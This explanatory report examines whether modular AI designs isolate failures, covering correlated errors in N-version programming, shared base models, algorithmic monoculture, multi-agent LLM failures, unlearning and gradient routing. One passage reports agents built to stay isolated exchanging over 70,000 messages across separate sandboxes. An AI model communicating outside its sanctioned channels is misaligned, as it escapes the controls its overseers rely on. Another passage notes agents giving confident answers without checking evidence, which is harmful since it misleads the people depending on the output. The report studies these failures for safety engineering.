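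These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already regulated by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to allow penalties for breaches.

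Under Article 25(4), the system's provider receives the information, so an outside auditor still has to get it from the provider. CERRE adds that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles defined in the Act. Fine-tuning, for example, can blend several companies' work in one model. The supplier of a widely used component also can't test it on the inputs it will receive in every customer's system, because that test requires access to the whole system.

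## Does a modular design keep one component's failure from spreading?

The last step in the argument for specialised components is that when one fails, the rest keep working, which engineers call failure isolation. Dividing a system into components can provide this only if they can work without one another's results and share no weakness.

### Chains, backups and separate services

Small error rates add up in a chain. If ten components are each right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the final result, the chain is right about 90% of the time. This happens even if no component causes another to break down. In the hospital's prescription system, the extractor can do its job perfectly and still pass on a dose that the reader got wrong.

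A system with backups, by contrast, fails only if every component doing the same job fails. Suppose there are three such components. If each fails 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each component's failures are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a power cut, disables all three at once. These happen 1% of the time, and the remaining failures coincide less than 0.1% of the time. The system therefore fails about 1.1% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Adding seven more backups would lower the figure only to about 1%.

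A modular design works best when its components serve separate purposes. Suppose a company runs ten services for different customers, and each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. If one general model ran all ten and was also down 1% of the time, customers would lose the same amount of service on average. But each failure of the general model would stop all ten services together, while the separate services would almost never all stop at once. The separate services would have small failures more often, with at least one of the ten down 9.6% of the time. The advantage disappears if the services all depend on a shared component, such as a login system.

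### Programs that fail together

Software backups may all contain the same mistake, a shared cause of failure that is harder to see than a power cut. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. Early calculations of its benefits were based on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

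Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

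Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two cases.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

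About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone.

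The experiment covered a single problem and short programs, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method was less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it was useless.

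Engineers also can't easily show that particular programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion. Checking this would take tens of billions of tests.

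AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 language models, each of which wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. There were 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, such as Claude Code and Gemini, and in 87 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs mistakenly used the circle that passes through three points as the smallest circle that contains them, though a smaller one can exist.

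Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting did less to prevent failures from shared mistakes. A group of three fails only when at least two members fail on the same input, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

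### Tightly coupled systems

One component's failure can also cause others to fail when they have no fault in common. Suppose three servers divide the work equally and each runs at 70% of its capacity. If one stops, the other two have to run at 105%, so they stop too. If each had been running at 60%, there would have been enough spare capacity to contain the failure, because the other two would have had to run at only 90%.

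The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general account of such accidents in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In what he calls a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, and operators have little time, slack or choice of methods for interrupting the sequence. In a loosely coupled system, such as a post office, work can wait while someone deals with a problem. Perrow also distinguishes systems by whether their parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see.

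Perrow argued that a system with both tight coupling and complex interactions will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are, because small faults will combine in a way nobody foresaw. Adding safety devices may not prevent this, since each device adds parts and connections. His theory is hard to test, because after an accident almost any large system can look complex and tightly coupled. But it does take into account how components interact and how tightly they are coupled, which a list of components leaves out.

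On this account, well-defined interfaces are not enough to make an AI system safe. A team of agents is still tightly coupled if each acts immediately on the previous agent's message. The hospital could loosen the coupling by holding all orders until a pharmacist has reviewed them, but patients would then wait longer for their medicine.

### Many components, one base model

Components of AI systems often share a cause of failure, because developers make many of them by prompting or fine-tuning the same base model. Suppose the hospital's extractor gets 5% of doses wrong, and a second language model checks its work and misses 10% of the errors. If the two models' mistakes are independent, 0.5% of orders contain an uncaught error. But suppose both use the same base model, and a weakness in it causes a fifth of the extractor's errors and makes the checker miss all of those. If the checker still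 misses 10% of the rest, 1.4% of orders contain an uncaught error. Using another company's model for the checker might help only partly, because language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, as Kim and Garg's study found.

The same problem can affect a whole industry. Researchers call the reliance of many organisations on one algorithm algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking.

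Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good.

| Position of the good candidate | Firm's own ranking | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 20% | 15% |
| Third | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them gets the good candidate 85% of the time. If each firm uses its own ranking, the firm that chooses first gets the good candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm has a 70% chance. It ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time, and in half of those second-place cases its first choice has already been hired. One of the two firms therefore gets the good candidate 88% of the time.

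Yet each firm has a reason to use the algorithm whatever the other does. If the other firm uses it, a firm's chance of getting the good candidate is 42.5% with the algorithm and 40.5% without. If the other firm doesn't, the chances are 50.5% and 44%. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm because it is more accurate, and together they hire worse people than if neither had used it.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare in that market.

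The effect on individual people can be much larger. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, independently, then all ten reject only about one suitable applicant in ten billion. If they all use the same model, they all reject the same 10%. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. The effect of sharing a base model was less consistent and depended on how developers had adapted it.

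### What goes wrong in teams of agents

Failures can also begin in the way components work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied logs from seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. According to the conference abstract, they identified 14 kinds of failure by analysing 150 logs with human experts, who agreed closely on how to label them. They then used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642 logs.

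| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Design of the system, including the agents' tasks and roles | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% |
| Checking of the results | 23.5% |

By this count, about a third of the failures arose between agents. That includes 13.2 percentage points for cases in which an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Without them, the share is about 19%. But failures in the other two categories can also spread between agents, since a missing check may let one agent's error reach the next. The share therefore depends a good deal on how one classifies such cases.

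*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two examples from teams of agents estimating probabilities. In one, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, the agents criticised each other's estimates and abandoned a correct minority view under pressure to agree. Extra communication can therefore spread errors as well as correct them.

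Such errors can go unnoticed, because a language model usually produces plausible output even from faulty input. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs by teams of agents often finish without a clear error signal.

Agents may also communicate when their designers intended them not to. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had separate sandboxes, or closed-off environments, so designing a system for isolation does not guarantee that its components will be isolated.

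### Confining the influence of training data

Developers can also build isolation into training. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), mainly so that a developer could remove a record from a trained system without retraining it from scratch. SISA divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models exchange no information during training. For each new case, the system combines the answers from all the models, as in an ensemble.

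If a hospital splits a million records into 20 equal shards and a patient asks it to delete their record, it has to retrain only the model for that record's shard, using 50,000 records instead of a million. SISA also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. Retraining can therefore start from the last copy saved before the patient's record was added.

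This design also limits the damage from a corrupted record, because the record can change only one model's vote. If 12 of the 20 models choose one label and eight choose another, the first label still wins even if the affected model switches its vote.

The main drawback is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA can stay accurate on simple tasks, but on complex ones it needs other methods, such as transfer learning, in which training starts from a model already trained on other data. If all 20 models start from the same pretrained model, they share its faults, and SISA can't remove the influence of a record used in that earlier training.

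Deletion also takes a lot of computation when many people request it at once, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. With 20 shards, the hospital would have to retrain about 13 of its 20 models on average to meet 20 requests for randomly chosen records.

### Confining a capability to removable parts

Gradient routing applies a similar idea inside one network. In ordinary training, every example can adjust any of the network's parameters. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) confined the adjustments from selected examples mainly or entirely to a region of the network chosen in advance. A developer can later delete this region and, if the method has worked, remove the capability the network learned from those examples.

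In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and used gradient routing to try to remove its ability to handle stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When they had labels for only some of these stories, gradient routing removed the ability more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled stories before training.

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. The chosen region learns about forests from the labelled stories, and it stays active when the network processes the unlabelled ones. It already helps predict those stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

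A more conventional modular design isolated the ability less well, even though it separated its components more strictly. It had one expert for the labelled forest stories and a second for everything else. The second expert learned about forests from the unlabelled stories, so deleting the first expert removed the ability only if every forest story had a label.

Gradient routing also made the network worse at the other stories, and the decline grew as the researchers routed more data. In a test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they tried to isolate knowledge of virology in one region. Deleting that region at first raised the model's log loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text, more than the 1.69 rise on hazardous biology text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. The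 loss ended 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on biology text. The method had therefore isolated some of the knowledge, but the rest of the network needed further training to recover from the deletion.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. This slowed the model's learning of other subjects by 6%. They then measured how much further training on biology was needed to restore the lost knowledge.

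| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the knowledge after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Improved gradient routing | 92 million |

The removal was therefore about as lasting as if the model had never seen the articles. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

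*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to several capabilities, each with its own module, so that a single training run produces versions of a model for users with different permissions. The method matched data filtering when all the relevant data was labelled, and removed capabilities far better than filtering when only some of it was. Isolation again improved with model size, up to 5 billion parameters. Even GPT-3 was 35 times as large, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested to matter for leading models.

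These methods confine particular knowledge but don't stop other kinds of fault from spreading. Removing that knowledge may also damage other knowledge that overlaps with it. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which require much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology.

### Limiting the damage

Since no design prevents every failure, engineers also try to limit the damage from each one. One way is to give each component only the permissions it needs. The hospital's extractor has to read the text of a prescription, but it doesn't need to see other patients' records or send orders to the pharmacy. If it malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it, it can still produce a wrong dose, but it can't leak those records.

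Checks between components can stop an error from spreading. In one test, Cemri and colleagues report a gain of 15.6% from better checking, compared with 9.4% from clearer roles. A format check would reject a prescription with no dose, but not one for 50 mg instead of 5 mg. To catch the wrong dose, the checker needs its own source of information, such as a table of safe limits. A second copy of the extractor's language model may repeat the mistake.

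The system also needs a way to respond when a check fails. Knight and Leveson describe a railway in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two programs to control its signals and turned the lights red if their results differed. Suppose each program is wrong in 1% of cases and a tenth of those errors are common to both. The programs would disagree in about 1.8% of cases, and the trains would stop. Both would be wrong in only about 0.11% of cases, compared with 1% for a single program, so the arrangement would turn most dangerous errors into delays even though the programs share some faults.

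An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself, and the crew had backup procedures for continuing the flight and landing safely. An AI system might fall back on a simpler program or a person. A fallback built on the same base model as the main component would be a poor choice, because both might fail at the same time.

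Engineers may also need to shut down one faulty component while the others keep running. They can do this only if they have decided in advance what will replace its output. For example, if the hospital switches off the component that reads handwriting, pharmacists could type in the prescriptions. The hospital could practise this for an hour each month to find out whether the extractor and the checker keep working.
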